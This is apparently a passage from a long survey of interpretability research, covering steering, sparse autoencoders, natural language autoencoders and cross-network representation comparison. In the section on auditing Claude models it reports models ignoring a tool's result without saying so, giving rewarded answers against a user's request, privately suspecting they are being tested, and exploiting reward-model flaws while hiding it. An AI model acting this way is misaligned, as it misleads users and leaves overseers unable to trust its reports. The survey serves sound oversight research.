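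The reverse test is better evidence because many different activations might produce the same outputs, as the 800 code vectors suggest. A search that matched only the outputs could have ended up far from the model's usual activations. Wurgaft and colleagues did help the search by confining it to the 32 components in which natural activations vary most. For months, letters and ages, they also discouraged unusually large activations. Within those limits, matching the behaviour was enough to recover much of the internal shape, though less of it for ages.

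The match also adds evidence about how the network's concepts are related. The curve shows that the model places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, and the interventions show that this arrangement affects its output. Separate steering vectors for Monday and Tuesday would show only that each can change the output. When Wurgaft and colleagues gave a larger Llama model harder questions, which involved adding as many as 20 days, the activations formed a series of circles arranged like a curved cylinder. Each circle represented the week, and moving the activations to circles for larger sums made the model less certain of the day.

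The relations can come from the prompt rather than from training data about particular words. In another experiment, the researchers assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of the nouns visited on a random walk across it. The model's activations formed a curved surface that matched the grid. Moving the activations across the surface in one direction changed the row of the predicted noun but left its column almost the same.

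They also tested a network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. Distances along its activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances in "behaviour", but this means little because they calculated behaviour from how close the activations were to points on the same curve. The pictures are more convincing. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump.

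Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose concepts with a known structure whose members are the answers. They supplied the positions on the grid, and the order of the letters and ages when fitting those curves. Nobody yet knows whether a concept such as flattery has a comparable shape, or how to find one without knowing what to look for.

### States the network never reaches

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the tiny network, swapping H₁ between two different inputs always does this (12 of the 16 swaps). For instance, taking H₁ from [1, 1] and H₂ from [0, 1] gives (0.60, 0.94), which doesn't match the activations for any of the four inputs. Swapping the rotated coordinate Y₁ never creates such a state, because every combination of Y₁ and Y₂ corresponds to a real input.

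Unnatural states matter because they may trigger computations that don't normally occur. Suppose a neuron turns on only when "heavy" and "flexible" are both strongly active, which never happens for the photographs in the dataset. A swap that activates both would turn this neuron on and might change the output. The researcher could then conclude that the network uses flexibility to recognize dumbbells, when it never does so in practice. Flexible mappings increase this risk, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem requires only that some activation leads to each answer, even if no input produces that activation.

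Some departures from natural activations are harmless. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS sets aside part of the activation space for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. A change confined to that part couldn't affect the result. To test whether a departure is harmless, a researcher can measure how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, then check whether the effect persists without the most distant cases.

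Steering along a fitted curve reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Points on the curve between two days may not correspond to any question, and combining 64 components from the curve with the rest of another prompt's activation can create a mixture that never occurs naturally. Wurgaft and colleagues measure the naturalness of the outputs, but an ordinary-looking output can come from a very unusual activation.

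Experiments that stay close to natural states can't always separate two properties. If every heavy object in the data is metal, only an unnatural state can show whether the network's score depends on weight or material. The best remedy is often to find or make an input that has one property without the other, such as a photograph of a heavy stone, and take the replacement activation from it.

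## Reading out many internal features at once

In every intervention so far, someone first had to choose what to change. In 2023, a researcher who was scaling up steering to Llama 2 complained that it was hard to guess which vectors would work, and that each attempt gave only a few bits of information about how well one vector worked. A list of the concepts the model represents at each layer would have helped. Sparse autoencoders are the most popular attempt to produce such a list, and most of the arguments about them concern whether the concepts on it are the model's own.

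### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

The method assumes that a network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons. It does so by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and using only a few of those directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Let x be the activations at one layer. The autoencoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

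x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f is a much longer list of numbers, σ sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, meaning a direction in activation space, and the matching number in f is the amount of that entry to add. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The squared term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. S(f) is a penalty for using too many entries, often the sum of the numbers in f, and λ sets its weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in f.

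In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries with up to 98,304 entries on a layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The activations at that layer consist of only 768 numbers. On average, 44 entries were active for each token. There are about 2⁵⁴⁹ ways to choose 44 entries out of 98,304, so the list of active entries for one token could contain up to 549 bits, not counting how strongly each entry is active. In practice it contains far less, because some combinations are much likelier than others.

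The entries have no names at first. To label one, a researcher usually collects passages in which it is active, asks a language model what they have in common, and then tests the answer on new passages. In a test called detection, another model reads the label and tries to pick out the passages in which the entry is active. In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain words marked and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the entry.

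Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled dictionaries of 32,768 entries this way and scored each label on 100 passages where its entry was active and 100 where it was inactive. The average detection score was 0.72. If we treat that as the share of passages judged correctly, with both kinds of error equally common, a typical label supplies about 0.14 of the one bit needed to tell whether its entry is active in a passage. So the label is often only a rough summary of the entry. For example, an entry that responds most strongly to "compared", "differently" and "greater" might detect those words, comparisons in general, or something else that tends to involve comparing.

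### A dictionary for a vision model

A large dictionary can contain features that nobody would have thought to test for. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a dictionary of 32,000 entries to DINOv2, a widely used vision model that learns from unlabelled pictures. They required every entry to be a weighted average of activations from real pictures, which makes the dictionary more stable. They trained linear readouts for three tasks and examined which entries each task relied on.

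Naming the object in a picture drew on entries from all over the dictionary, while outlining objects and estimating depth each drew on a compact group. The entries for outlining were active along the edges of objects. The entries for depth responded to converging lines, shadows, or changes in texture, which people also use to judge distance. Nobody had given the model any information about depth. Hundreds of other entries were active only at the model's "register" positions, which don't correspond to any part of the picture. These entries tracked properties of the whole scene, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

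For each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, two entries tended to dominate. One was active on the object, such as a rabbit. The other was active only in pictures that contained the object, and it was active everywhere except on the object itself. Fel and colleagues call the second kind "elsewhere" concepts and suggest that they make the model more robust by spreading the evidence for a rabbit across the picture. They also warn that a map of where an entry is active may be misleading, because the cause of the activation can be somewhere else in the picture.

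The sparsity limit might have created the exception for the rabbit itself. Suppose that every patch contains a signal meaning "there is a rabbit in this picture", and that patches on the rabbit also contain one meaning "this is rabbit". On the rabbit the two signals always occur together, so an autoencoder can use one entry instead of two by covering both with one direction. The general signal would then need its own entry only in the rest of the picture. Autoencoders for language models are known to do something similar, called absorption. For example, Paulo and Belrose describe how an entry for words that start with L can fail to activate on "lion" when "lion" has its own entry.

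A researcher could check this by training a linear probe for "rabbit in this picture" on background patches and applying it to patches on the rabbit. If the probe still responds there, the network has an ordinary concept of a rabbit being present, and the "elsewhere" part comes from the dictionary. If it doesn't, the "elsewhere" part comes from the network itself.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a dictionary stops changing once it is large enough, as someone who wants a complete list might hope. They used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, the smallest of which had 768 entries. These are four of the eight.

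| Entries | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error | Predictive performance preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5 |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 97.8 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0 |

The last column compares two sets of GPT-2's predictions, one made with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones and the other with zeros in their place. Even the final doubling in size reduced the error, so there was no obvious size at which to stop.

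To find out what the additional entries were for, Leask and colleagues moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Entries that reduced the error contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and most of them had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every entry in it. Entries that increased the error duplicated information it already had. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had low similarity to every entry in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had no similar entry.

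Many of the duplicates came from splitting. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues cite, one entry for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. But some duplicates resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, as if the autoencoder had combined them. Combining entries can lower the loss. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, with perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square". A dictionary with both entries represents a blue square by activating each at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single entry for "blue square" points halfway between them and needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ for an equally good reconstruction. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary will tend to list nine coloured shapes even if the network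 uses six concepts.

Leask and colleagues tried to reverse this by training another sparse autoencoder on the entries of the 49,152-entry dictionary. The new autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each original one. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. It split rugby into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

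The decomposition is useful evidence about how concepts relate, which a flat list leaves out. It also includes parts that most people wouldn't have predicted, such as the spelling of "rugby". But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original entries, and whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists may be in the rest. The decomposition also describes only directions, so an intervention would be needed to show that GPT-2 computes anything about Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible concepts, and advise choosing a size to suit the task.

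### Different random seeds

If a dictionary lists the network's own concepts, repeating the training should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. An entry counted as shared if it got the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

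Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, 30 per cent were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight, for a total of more than 100,000 such entries across the nine dictionaries.

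Many of those entries looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The nearest available partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing anything about court citations.

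Agreement was also lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations agreed more than those that keep only the k largest activations. Some earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries of the penalized type had found more than 90 per cent agreement.

A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the entries have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2, training on 5 million activations gave nearly as good a reconstruction as the reference, but only 2 per cent of the entries matched. At 50 million, 29 per cent matched. A researcher relying on the usual quality scores would have stopped adding data long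 before her list of concepts stopped changing.

Defenders reasonably reply that two dictionaries can describe the same thing with different entries. Suppose four entries in one dictionary lie along perpendicular directions e₁ to e₄ in activation space. Another run might instead produce (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/2, (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/2, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄)/2 and (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/2. Every new direction then has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one, so none would count as shared, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

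*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this idea on artificial data with 100 known features. Eighty had independent directions, and the other 20 shared a two-dimensional subspace. The 80 reappeared in almost every run with a new seed, while the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. Real dictionaries show a similar pattern, and Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that the unstable entries contribute little to reconstruction.

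This reply keeps the claim that autoencoders find something real in the network but gives up the claim that each entry is a concept. If only the subspace recurs, a researcher should report the subspace, because a label for any one direction inside it describes an accident of the random seed. The reply may not cover every orphan, though. An entry for court citations whose label scores well looks more like something the other run missed than an arbitrary mixture.

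### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels that score well show that the entries reflect what a network has learned. They fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping only the average and spread of each table of weights, which left the network unable to predict text at all. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

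Llama 3.1 wrote and tested labels for 100 entries sampled from each dictionary. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues suggest an explanation that takes one line of algebra. Text is already sparse, since any passage involves only a few of the many things that words can refer to. Suppose the inputs to a layer are x = Dz, where z is a mostly empty list of what is present and D is a table of directions. A random layer multiplies x by some matrix W, which gives

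Wx = (WD)z

The list z hasn't changed, so an autoencoder can recover it from the random layer's activations, using WD as its dictionary. The entries will have sensible labels because z was already sensible. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in small simulations the sparse structure also survived nonlinear layers.

This doesn't mean that dictionaries for trained networks are uninformative, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. They measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, entries at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained networks, entries became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing networks in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random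 ones. So comparing trained networks with random ones works well as long as we measure something other than how easy the entries are to label. An entry for the word "dumbbell" could come from either kind of network, but an entry that responds to a dumbbell, a set of instructions for lifting one and the French word *haltère* would be much better evidence of learning.

### The strong feature hypothesis

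Anthropic fitted a dictionary of 34 million entries to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and its researchers thought many times more features might remain to be found. Some people have hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none of them is dangerous. That plan depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that everything a network computes with is a direction in activation space and that each direction has a simple meaning a person can understand on its own. There is a lot of evidence for the weak version, that many concepts are directions, but that evidence doesn't establish the strong version.

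One objection is that a "simple meaning" has no fixed size. "Dog" might be one concept, a combination of traits, or a family of separate concepts for greyhounds, poodles and other breeds. The autoencoder can't settle this, because with enough entries it can give each training example its own. The reconstruction error would then be zero, but we would learn nothing about the network's concepts.

Some parts of a computation aren't about the input. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and someone who knew only which inputs made the counter equal to seven would find it baffling. If a network has variables like that, a researcher could understand them only through their role in the computation, but the usual labelling procedure is based on the text in which an entry is active. An entry's role may also be broader than its label. An entry that responds most strongly to a narrow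 class of phrases might, in a particular sentence, only track whether the subject is plural.

The most serious objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may choose a rook move because it leads to better positions. The program stores the decision but may not store the reason anywhere. Similarly, bacteria behave as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but no part of a bacterium represents that goal. If a network pursued a goal in this way, even a perfect list of its features would not include that goal.

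These arguments imply that a researcher learns very little from finding that a dictionary has no entry for deception. If the dictionary does have one, and changing it changes whether the model deceives people, she has learned something whichever hypothesis is right.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Days of the week lie on a circle in Llama's activations, as the experiments on curved steering confirmed. A dictionary made of straight lines represents a circle poorly. If only one entry can be active at a time, and it points at an angle θ away from the activation, the smallest possible squared error is sin²θ times the activation's squared length. Keeping the error below 1 per cent everywhere on the circle takes 32 entries, spaced about 11 degrees apart, and keeping it below a quarter of 1 per cent takes 63. A researcher comparing the two dictionaries would see 32 features split into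 63, even though the network has one concept in both cases.

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe a set of methods designed for such shapes. They group the dictionary's entries into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of the number of active entries:

x̂ = Σ D_b z_b, summed over the k blocks with the largest ‖z_b‖

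Here D_b contains the directions that make up block b, and z_b is a short list of coordinates. Two coordinates are enough to represent any point on a circle exactly, so one block can represent the whole week. In a test on artificial data made by adding curved shapes together, the blocks recovered the shapes much better than a sparse autoencoder did. The test was favourable because the data had exactly the structure the method assumes.

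Fel, Kowal and Byun fitted 32,000 blocks of 16 dimensions each to a real network, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They measured how many dimensions a block used by its stable rank, which is the total variance of its coordinates divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. A block with variances of 4, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 2. Most blocks used between two and four of their 16 dimensions. One block represented arches, and moving through it led from the foot of an arch to its top, both in viaducts and in the naves of churches. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving through another block produced a series of differently twisted pretzels.

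They also returned to InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at one angle. A single block contained all the angles. As the curve rotates through a full turn, one component of the block peaks once, another peaks twice, and so on. The component with two peaks explains why some of the curve neurons respond again when the curve is upside down, which had been a puzzle. Nobody had been looking for these components, and a list of separate curve features would have hidden them.

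Blocks have a weakness that mirrors the weakness of lines. Two separate concepts that usually occur together, such as a dumbbell and an arm, might share one block and look like a single two-dimensional concept. Minimising the reconstruction error won't always distinguish the dumbbell case from the pretzel case, so some other test is needed. Researchers should also run the same checks on blocks with new random seeds and untrained networks. Fel, Kowal and Byun acknowledge that any such method is a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured, and that different networks will probably need different ones. The ontology on any such list is therefore partly the tool's, and a concept is more credible if tools with different assumptions find it.

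### Turning activations into text and back

A dictionary still needs someone to interpret its entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the long list of numbers with a paragraph of English. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. The loss is the average of

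‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a text more likely if it led to a good reconstruction.

This loss does not require z to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both copies on its summaries. After this step the texts accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and after the main training for 60 to 80 per cent. To check whether the texts used a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the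 information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the texts repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language from faint clues. The auditors suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A steering experiment could have shown that a "Russian" direction exists, but without the texts nobody would have known to look for one.

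In another case, a user asked the model to work out a sum with a software tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The texts indicated that it was relying on an answer it had worked out in advance. An analysis using the older method, sparse autoencoders, confirmed this by finding a feature for "ends with 91" that was active while the model was still reading the question.

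Editing the texts provides a causal test. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text decoded from its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector might have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text produced a vector that made the model give odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd or even numbers.

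The audits also looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses, and counted the response if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of responses were counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its responses. The rate in ordinary programming sessions was 4 per cent. Because each response had 50 texts, a false alarm in one text per thousand would produce a rate of about 5 per cent, so the absolute figures mean little. The comparisons are more convincing, because the rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and fell or stayed level when they made the questions more realistic.

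### Fluent but unfaithful

The texts often contain false statements. For a passage about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, one text included the false claim that the passage referred to a particular chronicle. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. False statements were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning, even though the reconstructions had improved greatly.

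The loss function helps explain this. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same activation from "a Joseon chronicle" as from the name of one particular chronicle, the loss is nearly the same for both, so training doesn't favor the vaguer, true statement. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were false. Fluency isn't evidence of accuracy, because the verbalizer could already write well before it received any activations.

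Researchers can catch a false statement about the passage by reading the passage, but they can't easily catch a false statement about what the model is thinking. The verbalizer is also a powerful language model that can draw its own inferences, which matters for one of the paper's best results. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed flaws in the systems that score models' answers. The model learned to exploit the flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor given the verbalizer's texts could work out the underlying motive without seeing the training data. When the auditor used a sparse autoencoder instead, it found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the flaws.

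The verbalizer began as a copy of the model it was auditing, so its own weights contained the invented study. This weakens the apparent evidence that text can read out relations between concepts, because the verbalizer might have decoded only chocolate from the activation and supplied the rest from its own weights. The difference doesn't matter to an auditor, who wants to know what the model has learned. But someone studying the model's ontology still can't tell whether the model connects chocolate to the study while writing the recipe. Giving the same activations to a verbalizer that had never been trained on the study would help to distinguish these possibilities.

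### Concepts without words

A method that writes English can report a concept only if there is an English description of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of the information in its activations into words at all. For example, a model may be unable to name a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, even when researchers can detect the trigger in the activations by other means. If a network has concepts that people lack, those concepts are the most likely to be missing from the verbalizer's texts, and training the verbalizer on human-style summaries makes this worse.

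The texts left between 20 and 40 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of that is presumably noise, and some is detail that wouldn't fit into 500 tokens. The rest may include concepts the verbalizer can't express. To look for them, a researcher could subtract each reconstruction from the real activation and fit a dictionary of lines or blocks to what remains. An entry would be a candidate if it recurred with new random seeds and altering it changed the model's behaviour. The researcher might still be able to describe it herself. The components inside InceptionV1's curve block had no name until somebody plotted them, and "peaks twice in a full turn" describes one of them well enough.

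## Comparing concepts between networks, and between networks and people

A concept is a natural abstraction only if other learners converge on it too, so a complete list of one network's concepts wouldn't show which of them qualify. If one network's dumbbell concept includes an arm but the dumbbell concepts of twenty other networks don't, the arm probably comes from something peculiar to that network or its training data. If all of them include the arm, the cause could be the structure of the world, but it could also be that they all learned from the same photographs, so agreement alone doesn't establish a natural abstraction.

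Wentworth compared two image generators direction by direction. Most researchers who compare networks instead summarise the agreement in a single number.

### Measuring the similarity of two representations

A neuron in one network has no counterpart in another, so researchers usually compare relations among inputs. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, starts by giving both networks the same n inputs. For each network, the researcher calculates how different the activations are for every pair of inputs, for example with

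D(i, j) = 1 − corr(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the list of activations for input i. The similarity score is the correlation between D_A(i, j) and D_B(i, j) over all the pairs. Since the method needs only dissimilarities, she can also compare a network with brain scans or with people's odd-one-out judgments.

Another measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, ignores the distances and asks only which inputs are close together. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs that network A places nearest to input i. The score is

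(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

or the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. If the networks are unrelated, the expected score is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Either score discards nearly everything the experimenter recorded. A thousand inputs give 499,500 dissimilarities for each network, but a score between 0 and 1, reported to two decimal places, provides at most 6.7 bits. Reporting only that the score is above chance provides at most one bit. Suppose the neighbour score is 0.2 with k = 10. The networks might share two of the ten neighbours for every picture, or they might share all ten for a fifth of the pictures, such as all the animals, and none for the rest. The score is the same in both cases, but the neighbour lists would distinguish them.

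### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made such scores central to a debate about convergence. Huh and colleagues surveyed evidence that networks had become more alike over time, then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists resembled those of the vision models. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

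Even then, the result depended on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. The paper also notes that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model, and that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

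*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. For CKA, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of activations in a layer and n is the number of inputs. In the comparison of pictures and captions, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. Depth causes a separate problem, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 24-layer networks give 576 scores, and the highest of 576 chance results will be well above the average.

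Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recalculating the final score many times, and finding the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max{(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0}

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.14 to 0.10.

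Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With CKA, the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, but with shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours also didn't match across networks. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near which others.

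### What shared neighbours can show

Shuffling the captions tests whether two networks have anything in common, which is a low standard. Suppose the 1,024 pictures cover 32 topics with 32 pictures each, and in each network a picture's ten neighbours are drawn at random from its own topic. On average, the two networks will share 10/31 of their neighbours, a score of 0.32, when chance is 0.01. Calibration would barely lower this score, even though the networks have nothing finer than the topics in common.

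*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested the result on larger collections of up to a million pictures and captions, and found that the link between language ability and shared neighbours weakened. The overlap also fell sharply, which suggests that the networks share only coarse structure. In the example with 32 topics, each topic would contain 31,250 of the million pictures, and the score would drop to 0.0003.

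However, ten neighbours out of a million are much closer together than ten out of 1,024, so the larger test also requires finer agreement. If the researcher increased k in proportion, to about 9,800, the score in the example would return to 0.31. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the real collapse at least partly to this effect. The two explanations are compatible, since we would expect networks that share topics but not details to keep their score for broad neighbourhoods and lose it for narrow ones. Plotting the overlap at many values of k would show where the agreement stops.

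*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. One of its measures compares spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links. But each tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links always make up at least half of the tree. As expected, the overlap between trees that *From Plato to Aristotle* measured mostly repeated the overlap between nearest neighbours. The paper describes the different measures as stronger and weaker standards of agreement, and points out that the main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis meets one of the weakest standards, although the hypothesis claims the strongest.

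*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer language models as long as the captions are clean and informative. Vision and language models trained separately can be more alike than models trained to match pictures with text, but they remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. So there is good evidence for some convergence, but it doesn't show which concepts the networks share.

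### Translating without paired examples

Translating one network's representations into another's is a stricter test than looking for general agreement, because the translation has to get particular items right. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator for text embeddings. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often 768, that a model uses to represent a whole passage. In their scenario, someone has a database of embeddings from an unknown model but can't access that model or the original passages. She can use a different model, and she knows only that the passages are in English.

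Their method, vec2vec, converts embeddings from either model into a shared space and then into the other model's space. Let F₁ translate from the first model to the second, F₂ translate back, and R₁ send an embedding into the shared space and return it to where it started. Training combines four requirements:

- Another network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to do so.
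- R₁(x) should be close to x, so that the shared space preserves the embedding.
- F₂(F₁(x)) should be close to x, so that a round trip changes little.
- The product F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ) should be close to xᵢ·xⱼ, so that translation preserves relations between passages.

Each model contributes embeddings of a million passages, and the two sets of passages don't overlap, so the translator is never given the same passage in both forms. It can succeed only if the two clouds of points have the same irregular shape. If each cloud were a perfect circle, any rotation would fit equally well, and nothing would show which points corresponded.

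Jha and colleagues tested the translator on new passages. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same passage. The translator was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time between models built on different underlying networks, whereas guessing would be right 0.01 per cent of the time.

They also tested it on tweets and hospital records without retraining. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for some of the pairs.

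| Translation | Wikipedia questions and answers | Tweets (out of 800) | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| Stella to GTR | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| GTR to E5 | 84 | 53 | 1 |
| E5 to GTR | 82 | 80 | 1 |
| Stella to GTE | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is weak evidence that translation works, because Stella and GTE were both built on BERT and their embeddings also score 100 per cent without translation. The same is true, or nearly so, of every pair built on BERT when tested on Wikipedia text. Pairs built on different networks are a better test of translation, because their untranslated embeddings match only at chance.

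Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained on pictures as well as text, ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. Training was also unreliable. Between unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs with different random starting weights reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 between related models. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, but this can't explain their results, because even choosing the best of 15 runs by looking at the correct matches would supply at most 3.9 bits of information about those matches.

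For the pair of models examined, removing any one of several parts of the training reduced the translation accuracy to zero. Cutting one model's embeddings from a million to 10,000 reduced it to 1 per cent, although 50,000 were enough for 81 per cent. A failed translation is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent text differently, since the training may simply have gone wrong.

The experiment also shows that a high average similarity score is weak evidence that the matches are right. Embeddings translated from Granite to GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct ones, and 95 per cent of the matches were right. A standard matching algorithm reached a similarity of 0.85 but got almost no matches right, even though it had the advantage of using embeddings of the same passages from both models. GTE's embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, so an average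 of many of them is close to every embedding but doesn't identify any particular passage.

### What 8,500 bits are about

Suppose a translator correctly matches 1,000 passages. There are 1,000! ways to pair two sets of 1,000 items, so a perfect match singles out one possibility worth

log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits

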